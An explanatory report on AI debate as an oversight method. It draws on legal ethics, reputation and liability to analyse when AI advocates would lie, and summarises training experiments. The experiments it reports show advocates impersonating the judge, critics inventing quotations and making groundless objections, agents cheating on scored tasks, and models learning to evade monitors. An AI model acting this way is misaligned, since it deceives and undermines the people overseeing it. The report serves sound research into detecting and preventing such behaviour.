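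| Advocates | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
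| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. Their rate of false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts.

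Elasky and colleagues say success requires a critic who outperforms the judge and a judge who checks the critic's claims. The last two pairings met neither condition. The critic scored slightly lower than a judge who saw only the answer for gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair.

The judges in those pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken. If a critic objects that a program fails on an empty list, for example, a judge who checks will trace what the program does with that input, while one who only summarises will report that the critic raised the concern. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether debate would help if only one of them held.

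The results suggest that copies of a model can catch a good share of its mistakes, at least in programming and logic. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly when they acted as critics. A critic that approved every answer would score no higher than the model's success rate at solving. So a model that solves 70% of problems and judges 85% of its answers correctly must catch at least half of the wrong ones.

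When critics were wrong, they had usually approved a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a right one, which fits the worry about shared blind spots. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, so they probably caught few mistakes that the critic had missed.

The judge in every pairing also came from the same family of related models, made by one developer, as the advocates. A misconception common to the family could therefore go undetected by the author, critic and judge. Elasky and colleagues planned to test critics from other families but had not reported any results by June 2026.

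### Critics from other families

The closest substitute for those results comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), in which 37 models solved problems and checked each other's solutions. The paper measures the gain from a checker as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

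For the strongest models in the study, checking helped most with solutions from other model families, less with solutions from their own family, and very little with their own solutions. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

Part of the reason may be that strong models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check by the same model would then add little. This self-checking doesn't help debate much, though, because Bob still has to find the mistakes it misses.

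A better defence of self-play is that nobody rewarded these checkers for finding faults, whereas debate training does reward Bob for this. That might stop him from trusting arguments that resemble his own, but it would not give the model facts it never learned. Lu and colleagues found checking more useful for mathematical and logical problems than for questions of factual knowledge, where a checker needs to know much the same things as the author.

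A model from another family is only partly independent, too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. After controlling for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and by about 7 on a second.

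More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. If it continues, a critic from another company will offer less and less protection against the mistakes that a copy misses.

Even so, a varied group of critics may include one that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers must have been guesses. But unlike a lone voter, a lone critic that is right can show the judge the relevant statute.

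In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues brought existing models into training as outside critics without training the critics themselves, and the results were no better than with no critic. They concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, however, an ordinary prompted critic usually improved the accuracy of the answers, and selecting the most effective critiques produced no measurable further gain.

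The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of several samples on a small set of questions and didn't update the models, so Alice had no chance to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses over a long training run. If that explains the difference, an outside critic would need training too. Kenton and colleagues note that separate models for Alice and Bob would need twice the memory, but warn that a shared model may learn each role less well.

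A release decision needs only a few debates, so it could be practical for a company to have both a copy of its own model and another company's model attack the same report. The D.C. Bar's concern about public confidence also matters more for these decisions, because outsiders have good reason to doubt an approval if the developer's own model was the only critic.

### Planting errors to compare critics

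Researchers could measure how much a copy misses by planting errors in otherwise sound reports and comparing critics from the advocate's model family with critics from another. They would take two models of similar ability from different companies and collect the mistakes each makes on at least nine of ten fresh attempts at a problem. They should keep the mistakes both models make, because removing them would make the outside critic look more independent than it is. To test for missed lies, they would tell each model to insert a claim it had earlier identified as false and defend it.

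Both models would then criticise all the reports, including some with no planted errors, to measure false alarms. Each model needs to check both sets of errors because one may be the better critic. If shared blind spots are a serious problem, each model will catch more of the other's mistakes than of its own. If copies are better at catching each other's lies, as supporters of self-play expect, each model will catch more of its own lies than of the other's.

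The researchers should record the judge's verdicts as well as the critics' objections, because Elasky and colleagues' failed pairings show that a judge may not check an objection. They should also repeat the test after training the critics with debate rewards. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 20% detection rate from 50% would take about 40 faulty reports per condition, and telling 30% from 40% would take about 360.

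Developers could keep using one model on both sides, which is cheaper, if trained copies caught nearly as many mistakes as outside critics. If the copies still missed most of the mistakes that outside critics caught, self-play would keep rewarding those mistakes, and developers would need a second family of models, at least for release decisions.

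## Licences, reputation and careers as checks on advocates

If a judge catches an AI advocate lying, the advocate loses one debate at worst. A lawyer caught lying to a court can also lose money, clients and a licence, and in rare cases goes to prison. Sceptics of AI debate think these further consequences keep lawyers honest in court. Whether anything can replace them for AI advocates depends mainly on how often someone detects the lies.

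### What lawyers owe the court

Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules gives US lawyers a duty of candour. They may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court or offer evidence they know to be false. A lawyer who knows of a binding precedent that hurts the client's case must disclose it if the opponent overlooks it. A lawyer who discovers that earlier evidence was false must correct it, if necessary by telling the court what the client said in confidence.

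AI debate can instead discourage debaters from correcting their own mistakes. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, if Alice realises halfway through that a figure she quoted is wrong, she loses the debate by admitting it.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers carelessness as well as lying. By signing a document, a lawyer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have support and its legal arguments are not frivolous. A court can penalise the lawyer and usually the law firm too, but only as much as needed to deter a repetition.

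English courts have similar powers, which the High Court listed in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They can criticise a lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay costs, refer the case to a professional regulator or begin proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. Deliberately deceiving a court can also amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. In 2008, a barrister who had arranged for someone else to put a fake precedent before a court was sentenced to 12 months in prison, and he lost his licence to practise.

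Reputation checks lawyers without any hearing. A judge who trusts a lawyer can accept a citation without looking it up, and a lawyer who loses that trust can expect judges to check everything afterwards. The lawyer will probably appear before the same courts for decades, so losing their trust can do far more damage than any fine.

### How reputation helps hostile clients cooperate

Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argue that lawyers' reputations can discourage lies and can also help two clients who distrust each other to cooperate.

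Suppose two parties are fighting over $100, and each holds information that would help the other. Each can hand everything over or hide what is unfavourable. If one party hides information, the other must spend $15 to extract part of it.

| | First party receives | Second party receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | $50 | $50 |
| Only the first discloses | $15 | $70 |
| Only the second discloses | $70 | $15 |
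| Both hide | $35 | $35 |

Each party does better by hiding, whatever the other does. It gets $70 instead of $50 if the other discloses, and $35 instead of $15 if the other hides. Both therefore hide and get $35 each, although they would have got $50 each if both had disclosed. A contract to disclose everything would solve the problem if a judge could enforce it, but a judge who doesn't know what is in a party's files can't easily tell whether that party has disclosed everything.

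Suppose some lawyers are known for disclosing everything, and each client has to name a lawyer before the case begins. A client can safely choose a cooperative lawyer because switching costs little at that stage if the opponent chooses a combative one. Switching later is expensive because a new lawyer has to learn the whole case. Clients will pay extra for a cooperative lawyer, who would lose that extra income by withholding information. The arrangement holds as long as the reputation is worth more to the lawyer than any bribe the client would pay to have information withheld.

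The arrangement also depends on a distinction between misconduct that others can observe and misconduct they can verify. An experienced opponent may know that a lawyer is hiding documents without being able to prove it. A court can't act on that knowledge, but the opponent can warn other lawyers, which damages the offender's reputation.

Gilson and Mnookin describe two ways this can fail. The two lawyers may prolong the case together because both are earning fees, or a lawyer who depends on one big client may give in to that client's demands. They report cooperation among some leading family lawyers in California, but also a widespread view that commercial litigation has become more combative.

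AI debate lacks the informal warnings that lawyers give each other about dishonest colleagues. If one debater, Bob, knows that his opponent, Alice, has lied but can't prove it to the judge, he has nobody else to tell. Developers could record his complaints, but because he is rewarded for winning, he gains from accusing Alice whether or not she lied. Lawyers have a reason to be more selective, since colleagues would soon stop listening to one who complained about every opponent.

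### Invented citations

Courts have recently applied these rules to text written by machines. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed arguments that relied on judicial decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11.

In *Ayinde*, a homeless man challenged a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor could not find them and asked for copies. The barrister drafted the reply, which called the problem "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each and had both referred to their regulators.

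The barrister denied using AI to write the document, and the judge could not determine whether she had. The case later went to the High Court, where two senior judges concluded that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and then denied it in a signed statement, and that either would be contempt. They decided against starting contempt proceedings, partly because a short hearing could not easily settle the disputed facts.

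The judges treated AI output like a trainee's work. The lawyer who puts it before a court must check it and answer for its mistakes. The judges also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps against misuse, and warned that courts would ask whether they had. Guidance for judges in England and Wales likewise makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025).

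Invented citations should be easy to deter because anyone with access to a legal database can expose them, but the threat of punishment didn't prevent them in these cases. The lawyers in *Mata* had almost nothing to gain from the false citations and a great deal to lose, which suggests that they never weighed the risk. Penalties do less to deter people who haven't checked their claims than people who know they are lying.

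### When honesty pays for a lawyer

For a lawyer who does weigh the risk, honesty pays when the chance of detection multiplied by what the lawyer would lose exceeds the gain from lying:

chance of detection × career value at risk > gain

Suppose a lie would earn a lawyer $50,000, opponents or judges would detect it 10% of the time, and detection would end a career worth $2 million. The expected loss is $200,000, four times the gain, so the lawyer stays honest. Lying pays only if the chance of detection is below 2.5%.

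The deterrent is weaker under more cautious assumptions. A lawyer close to retirement may have only $400,000 left to earn, which reduces the expected loss to $40,000. Many lawyers also keep their licences after a court has caught them lying. If only one detected lie in five ended a career, and the rest cost nothing, the expected loss would again be $40,000 for the lawyer with $2 million at stake. Many lawyers in that position would still tell the truth out of conscience, which the formula leaves out.

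### When training reinforces lying

AI advocates have no career to lose, but developers can subtract a penalty from an advocate's reward whenever a judge finds that it lied. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, training reinforces lying when:

added chance of winning > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose lying raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.2, and the judge detects 10% of her lies. The penalty must then exceed 2, or twice the value of a win, for honesty to be rewarded more than lying. The table applies both conditions to other detection rates.

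| Chance of detection | Lawyer's expected loss, against a $50,000 gain | Training penalty that cancels a 0.2 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400,000 | 1 |
| 10% | $200,000 | 2 |
| 2.5% | $50,000 | 8 |
| 1% | $20,000 | 20 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | 200 |

The two conditions look alike but work differently. A threat affects lawyers before they do anything wrong, and only if they think ahead. Training doesn't require Alice to think ahead, because the algorithm makes her less likely to lie after debates in which lying lowered her score. That tendency can persist after training, when the penalties have stopped. A developer could therefore, in principle, produce an advocate that rarely lies even though it has nothing to lose.

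Developers can also set the penalty as high as they like. A lawyer can lose only one career, so the threat in the example no longer deters misconduct if the chance of detection is below 2.5%. Training could impose a penalty equivalent to losing 20 or 200 careers.

But very large penalties also cause problems. If each lie has a 1% chance of being detected, Alice has a 37% chance of telling 100 lies without a penalty. Until she is penalised, each extra win she gets by lying reinforces the lying.

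Large penalties also fall on honest advocates that the judge wrongly believes to be lying. If this happens to honest advocates in 5% of debates, honesty has an expected cost too, and what discourages lying is the difference between the two rates:

(chance of detection − chance of wrongful accusation) × penalty > added chance of winning

If the judge catches 10% of dishonest advocates and wrongly accuses 5% of honest ones, the penalty has to exceed 4 instead of 2. If the judge accuses honest and dishonest advocates equally often, no penalty deters dishonesty.

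Wrongful penalties can also teach advocates to withhold accurate evidence. Suppose Alice could quote an accurate but surprising earnings figure that would raise her chance of winning by 0.1. If quoting it carries an extra 5% risk of a wrongful penalty of 4, her expected penalty rises by 0.2, so training teaches her to leave the figure out. The judge then hears fewer lies but also less evidence.

Legal economists have long proposed raising penalties when misconduct becomes harder to detect, and Gilson and Mnookin mention this as a remedy for lawyers who collude. They also suggest that clients get better at detecting misconduct themselves. In training, better detection is the safer remedy because it widens the gap between liars and honest advocates, while a higher penalty only magnifies whatever gap there is. Gilson and Mnookin quote Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, who said of abusive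 demands for documents that "[w]e cannot prevent what we cannot detect", and developers face the same limit as courts.

### Automatic loss for a proven lie

The simplest substitute for professional discipline is to make an advocate lose the debate if its opponent exposes a lie. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that developers tell judges to punish misleading statements that the other side exposes, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. An advocate loses over a single exposed flaw, however many good arguments it has made.

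In some respects this rule is stricter than the law. English courts can't find a lawyer in contempt for negligence alone, so they have to establish what the lawyer knew or believed. A debate judge can penalise a misleading statement without asking whether the advocate knew it was misleading, which is useful because nobody can establish what a model knew by cross-examining it.

But automatic loss is a small penalty, since it takes away at most one win. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning if she is honest and a 70% chance if she lies and nobody notices. If the judge detects 10% of her lies, she wins 63% of the debates in which she lies, which is still more than she would win honestly. Honesty would give her the better chance only if the judge detected more than about 29% of her lies. If she had a 20% chance when honest and a 40% chance with an unnoticed lie, the judge would have to detect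 more than 50%. The rule therefore deters lying least when an advocate has a bad case, which is when it has the most reason to lie.

Irving and colleagues noticed a related problem. An advocate that expects to lose may take the risk of misleading the judge, just as a Go player who is behind takes risks, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. They suggested that judges could award scores between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner.

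Michael and colleagues scored each human debater in their experiment by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. If the judge was undecided, each side scored −1. A debater who moved the judge from 50% to 99% confidence in their answer gained about 1 point, while a debater whose judge became 99% sure of the other answer lost 5.6. A debater caught in an obvious lie could therefore lose several times what a successful lie would gain. However, honest debaters who lost badly received the same penalty, and the scores only decided people's places on a leaderboard.

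Michael and colleagues nevertheless dropped the rule that a debater who lies automatically loses, partly because debaters sometimes misread the story and judges couldn't always tell whether a debater had lied. In 8% of the wrong debate verdicts they examined (only about two debates), the honest side had said something false and the other side had exposed it. Automatic loss would have guaranteed the wrong result in those debates.

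They expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, presumably because skilled honest debaters make fewer mistakes and so would be wrongly accused less often. But skilled liars are also harder to catch. The penalty depends on liars being penalised more often than honest debaters, and that difference could grow or shrink.

In a zero-sum game, Bob gains whatever Alice loses, so a penalty larger than one win, such as 4, gives him a strong reason to accuse her falsely. If Bob doesn't receive the penalty, Alice and Bob have a higher combined score when lies stay hidden. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid shared interests of this kind, because advocates that gain together could agree on lies that sound consistent. Developers could also penalise false accusations, but the judge would then have to recognise them. Courts have struggled with the equivalent problem.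 Gilson and Mnookin note that US law defines malicious prosecution, the claim against someone who sues in bad faith, so narrowly that it excludes most misconduct.

### Public records of how models behave

A lawyer's reputation covers conduct that no court has punished, and public tests of AI models might do something similar. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat at tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

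Differences that large give customers a reason to prefer one developer to another. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes they will start a "race to the top". A company looking for an outside critic before deciding on a release could use such a record much as a client uses a lawyer's reputation.

Even the best score is some cause for concern. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an agent with a rate of 0.8% had 100 such chances in a day, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

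A model's record also varies with the test. Gray Swan found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the same model cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a separate test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench, and the next-lowest was 39%. Both results could be right, since the tests present different opportunities to cheat, but neither test measures how often a model would lie to a judge in a debate.

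Testers can only record the cheating they detect. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. The five models it tested cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum estimates, because AISI warned that it may have missed some cheating. When testers asked the models about their behaviour, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases, so developers can't rely on confessions to reveal what testers miss.

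Lawyers protect their reputations because they will need them next year. A model doesn't lose income when its score is published, and its developer may replace it within months. The developer has the lasting reputation, much like a law firm. Gilson and Mnookin thought firms might protect reputations better than individual lawyers, but noted that a firm's interests can conflict with those of its lawyers. A developer has the same problem with a model rewarded in training for winning, and a bad public score leads to a better model only if the developer changes the training. The developer could also train the model to pass the published test, which would improve its score without making it more honest elsewhere.

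The testers need reputations too. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 new safety tests developed with Nvidia, one of the companies it evaluates. Nvidia's models still did badly, and one had the worst result for resisting hidden malicious instructions, so there is no sign that the partnership has improved their scores.

### Making developers answer for their advocates

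In *Ayinde*, a licensed lawyer had put the false citations before the court, so the judges didn't need to discipline a chatbot. Lawmakers could similarly hold a developer liable for harm done by an AI advocate it trained. The developer has money to lose and can change the advocate's penalties, its judge and how much it is checked.

Liability, like the threat to a lawyer's career, deters in proportion to the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by training with a weaker judge, and this would cause $500 million of harm. If the victims could prove the connection 5% of the time, the expected cost would be $25 million, and the developer would pay for the better judge. At 1%, the expected cost would be $5 million, and the weaker judge would be cheaper. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so once damages exceed its assets,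 greater harm adds nothing to the deterrent.

Proof is harder here than in the citation cases. A claimant would have to show that an advocate misled a judge and that this caused the harm, perhaps after thousands of training verdicts had shaped the system. No court could examine each verdict. Liability works better for decisions to release a system, because a known company made a single decision and the records may still exist.

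Outside auditors could detect problems that victims cannot see. They could read the training records, compare the penalties with measured detection rates and check what happened to advocates that judges caught lying. They could also have an advocate tell lies the auditors had chosen in advance, and count how many the judge noticed. To tell a 10% detection rate from a 5% one by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 430 lies at each rate. Such an audit improves on a fine because it measures the detection rate, on which every penalty depends.

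Its weakness is that the auditors choose the lies, and a trained advocate may have found kinds the auditors would never think of. An auditor who knows less than the advocate may not recognise such a lie in a transcript. Auditors whom the developer pays and can replace also have a reason not to look thoroughly, like a lawyer who depends on one big client.

### Honesty or better concealment

Penalties, public records and audits all depend on somebody noticing a lie. Training an advocate on the consequences of being caught could make it more honest, or better at choosing lies that nobody will notice. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models aware of monitoring can learn during training that evading the monitor is the most efficient way to earn their reward. If so, the chance of detection falls as training continues, and a penalty that was large enough to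 deter lying at the start becomes too small.

Researchers could find out which lesson advocates learn by giving them two kinds of opportunity to lie. In half the debates about a report, Bob would have the whole archive and could expose a false claim. In the other half, the researchers would remove from Bob's copy the file that disproved the claim, but they and Alice would still have it. Alice would be able to tell which kind of debate she was in. The researchers would penalise only the lies that Bob exposed, testing several penalties between 1 and 20, and then count all of Alice's lies in new debates.

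If Alice learned honesty from the penalties, she would lie less often in both halves. If she learned concealment, she would stop lying only when Bob could catch her. The researchers should also count how often she leaves out true but surprising evidence, since an advocate that has learned to say very little would pass a test that counted only lies.

The same experiment could test whether public records are a useful guide to honesty. If models with low cheating rates on the trackers also told fewer lies in debates where Bob lacked the file, a company would have some grounds for trusting a model's reputation when it can't check the model's claims. If the rankings didn't match, a good public score would be weak evidence of how an advocate behaves when nobody can catch it, and developers would have to spend the money on detection instead.

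## Repeated play against the same judge

A lawyer who appears before the same judge for years has a reason to be honest, because the judge will remember a lie. The lawyer also learns which arguments that judge tends to believe. An AI advocate in training may face one judge far more often than any lawyer could, and it keeps learning about that judge. But a frozen judge remembers nothing from one debate to the next, so the advocate doesn't have the lawyer's reason to be honest.

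### Repeat players in court

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters and repeat players. A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car accident, may go to court once in a lifetime. A repeat player, such as the insurance company on the other side, fights hundreds of similar cases.

Galanter argued that repeat players have an advantage even when the judge is fair. They know what usually happens and can prepare for it, for instance by writing contracts with future disputes in mind. They employ specialists and get to know the court's staff. An insurer can risk losing some cases if it does well on average, whereas an injured person with only one claim may have to accept a low offer because losing would be a disaster. Repeat players can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent for them and fight those that might set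 a good one.

Debate training greatly strengthens two of these advantages. Every verdict gives the training algorithm information about the judge, and training reinforces a tactic that loses many debates if it still wins more than the alternatives. Precedent has no equivalent in debate training with a frozen judge, because no verdict changes how that judge decides the next debate.

Galanter's repeat players gain at the expense of less experienced opponents. In self-play, both sides have the same experience of the judge. If their roles were also equal, neither would gain an advantage over the other, but both might learn to win in ways unrelated to the truth.

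Courts make it harder for litigants to choose a judge they know will suit them. Most US federal trial courts assign cases at random, although no statute requires it. Random assignment can't prevent judge-shopping where a branch of the court has only one judge. In 2021, nearly a quarter of new US patent cases went to a single judge in Waco, Texas, because anyone who filed there could be sure of getting him. The following year, the district's chief judge ordered the court to spread new Waco patent cases at random among 12 judges.

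US federal judges must recuse themselves if someone could reasonably question their impartiality, for example because they own shares in a company involved in the case, but they can stay if they are merely predictable. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court said that a judge's rulings alone almost never justify recusal. A frozen judge model that always favours the longer argument has no stake in the outcome, so recusal rules would leave it in place. Random assignment of judges is a more useful precedent for AI debate.

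### How a successful trick becomes a habit

If each false argument has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 18% for 20 attempts and 87% for 200. A dishonest lawyer might take several years to make 20 attempts, while 200 debates are a small part of a training run.

If a judge accepts 1% of false arguments, an advocate's chance of repeating a success depends on why the first one worked. If the judge made a random slip, the same argument will have a 1% chance next time too, and the advocate has learned nothing useful. But the judge may instead always accept one type of false argument in 100 and never accept the other 99. An advocate that finds that type can win with it every time.

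Reinforcement learning then leads the advocate to use the argument habitually, because it makes whatever scored well more likely. Suppose the odds of using the successful argument start at 1 to 99, and each round of training raises them by 10%. The odds are even after about 48 rounds, and after about 71 the advocate uses the argument 90% of the time.

Averaging several votes from the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time. It may even make the error easier to exploit, because the reward for exploiting it becomes more consistent.

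A human judge who heard the same bad argument 50 times would probably become suspicious. A frozen judge treats the fiftieth hearing like the first, so the training procedure needs another source of suspicion, which in debate is the opponent.

### A long training run with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent can do this job over a full training run. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back from training. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

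The baseline left out Bob, so the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. Another condition replaced the judge with an answer key to show roughly how much the model could learn from perfect rewards.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading Alice alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge reading Alice and Bob | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

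The baseline fell 4.7 percentage points short of the answer key, and debate recovered 2.1 of them (about 45%), a modest gain. The drop in accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when it starts and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The researchers tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, which is 1 when they always match and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily while Alice's rewards rose, but with debate it stayed stable for much longer.

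The baseline transcripts show that Alice had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob, use authoritative language, and sometimes declare the problem itself flawed. She impersonated the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. No court would let a lawyer add a page to the file in the judge's name, but nothing in the baseline penalised Alice for doing the equivalent.

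Other changes to the single-advocate format didn't help. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when it compared two of her solutions side by side. When she had to number her steps and keep them short, her accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The opponent, Bob, won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, until the researchers set word limits. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about the experiment that accuracy collapsed without the limits. Bob also had the advantage of speaking second, since he could tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while Alice had to write a solution that would survive any critique he might make.

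The researchers enforced the limits by reducing Bob's reward in proportion to how far he exceeded them. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, much as limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over human debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. He also used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic" flaw.

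Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate training will probably lead advocates to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. This qualifies their main result, because debate protected the judge from Alice, but protecting it from Bob also took word limits, which someone had to choose after noticing the problem. A developer without an answer key might have noticed that Bob was winning unusually often, but would not have known whether he deserved to win.

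They mind Bob's conduct less than a court would, because after training they discard him and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Bob's job is closer to a prosecutor's, though, since he attacks Alice's solution. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as his pressure makes Alice's answers better.

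In one experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge's performance more stable and brought Alice's accuracy nearly up to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies brought no benefit with the normal judge. With the weakened judge, Alice's replies contained words in capitals and accusations too.

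The researchers also used the answer key to test whether Bob could become a better critic. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. In either case, a frozen judge limits what honest argument can achieve and also gives dishonest argument a fixed target.

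### Why two similar experiments came out differently

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues also trained advocates on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, and the solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to win with groundless objections, and the judge's performance got worse during training, whereas it stayed stable in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

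Solutions could improve while the judge got worse, perhaps because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 98% of wrong ones. The judge is then mistaken about most right solutions, but it still accepts 10% of them and only 2% of wrong ones, so training still favours right solutions. If the critic improved until the judge rejected everything, the difference would disappear and the solver would have nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

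Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the problems. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, which their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could mostly solve before training. The judge was also nearly as accurate as it could be. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), artificially weakening it. Easy problems may also push a critic towards groundless objections, because when nearly every solution is right, an honest critic has little to say and most of what a critic can win comes from misleading the judge.

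The word limits probably mattered too, since Kenton and colleagues' runs went wrong without them. The judges' ability may also have mattered. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. No one has tested any of these explanations directly by running both sets of problems with the same models, judge and word limits.

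### Selection without training

Arcadia Alignment optimized against the judge without training any models. It used best-of-N selection, which generates many answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. It could then calculate what would happen if each side picked its best text from a small random sample.

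Selecting the best of several draws is mild pressure compared with training. If the solver picks the best of ten draws from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite solution has a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or 18%, chance of being chosen, up from 2% with a single draw. Even so, when the solver selected from more draws and the judge had no critic, accuracy on programming problems fell while the judge's approval rose. The same selection raised accuracy on a set of visual puzzles by about 20 points.

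Adding a critic reduced the damage on both the programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Adding a rebuttal then helped with programming and the puzzles but hurt with the proofs. Picking the critic's best texts produced no measurable gain, possibly because there were only 28 questions.

| Experiment | Accuracy of answers | What happened to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Rose, then fell | Performance got steadily worse |
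| Kenton and colleagues, critic with word limit | Rose and held | Performance stayed stable for much longer |
| Wells and colleagues, critic | Rose | Critic won with groundless objections |
| Arcadia Alignment, no critic (programming) | Fell | Approved more answers |
| Arcadia Alignment, critic (programming) | Rose | Approved fewer answers |

Best-of-N selection starts afresh with each question, so a trick that works on one problem doesn't become more likely on the next, as it would in training. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation, because training may favour tricks that work on a judge whatever the question. Impersonating the judge, which Alice learned in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, is such a trick. Best-of-N can therefore rule out, with little compute, a debate format that fails under mild pressure, but a format that passes could still fail in a long training run.

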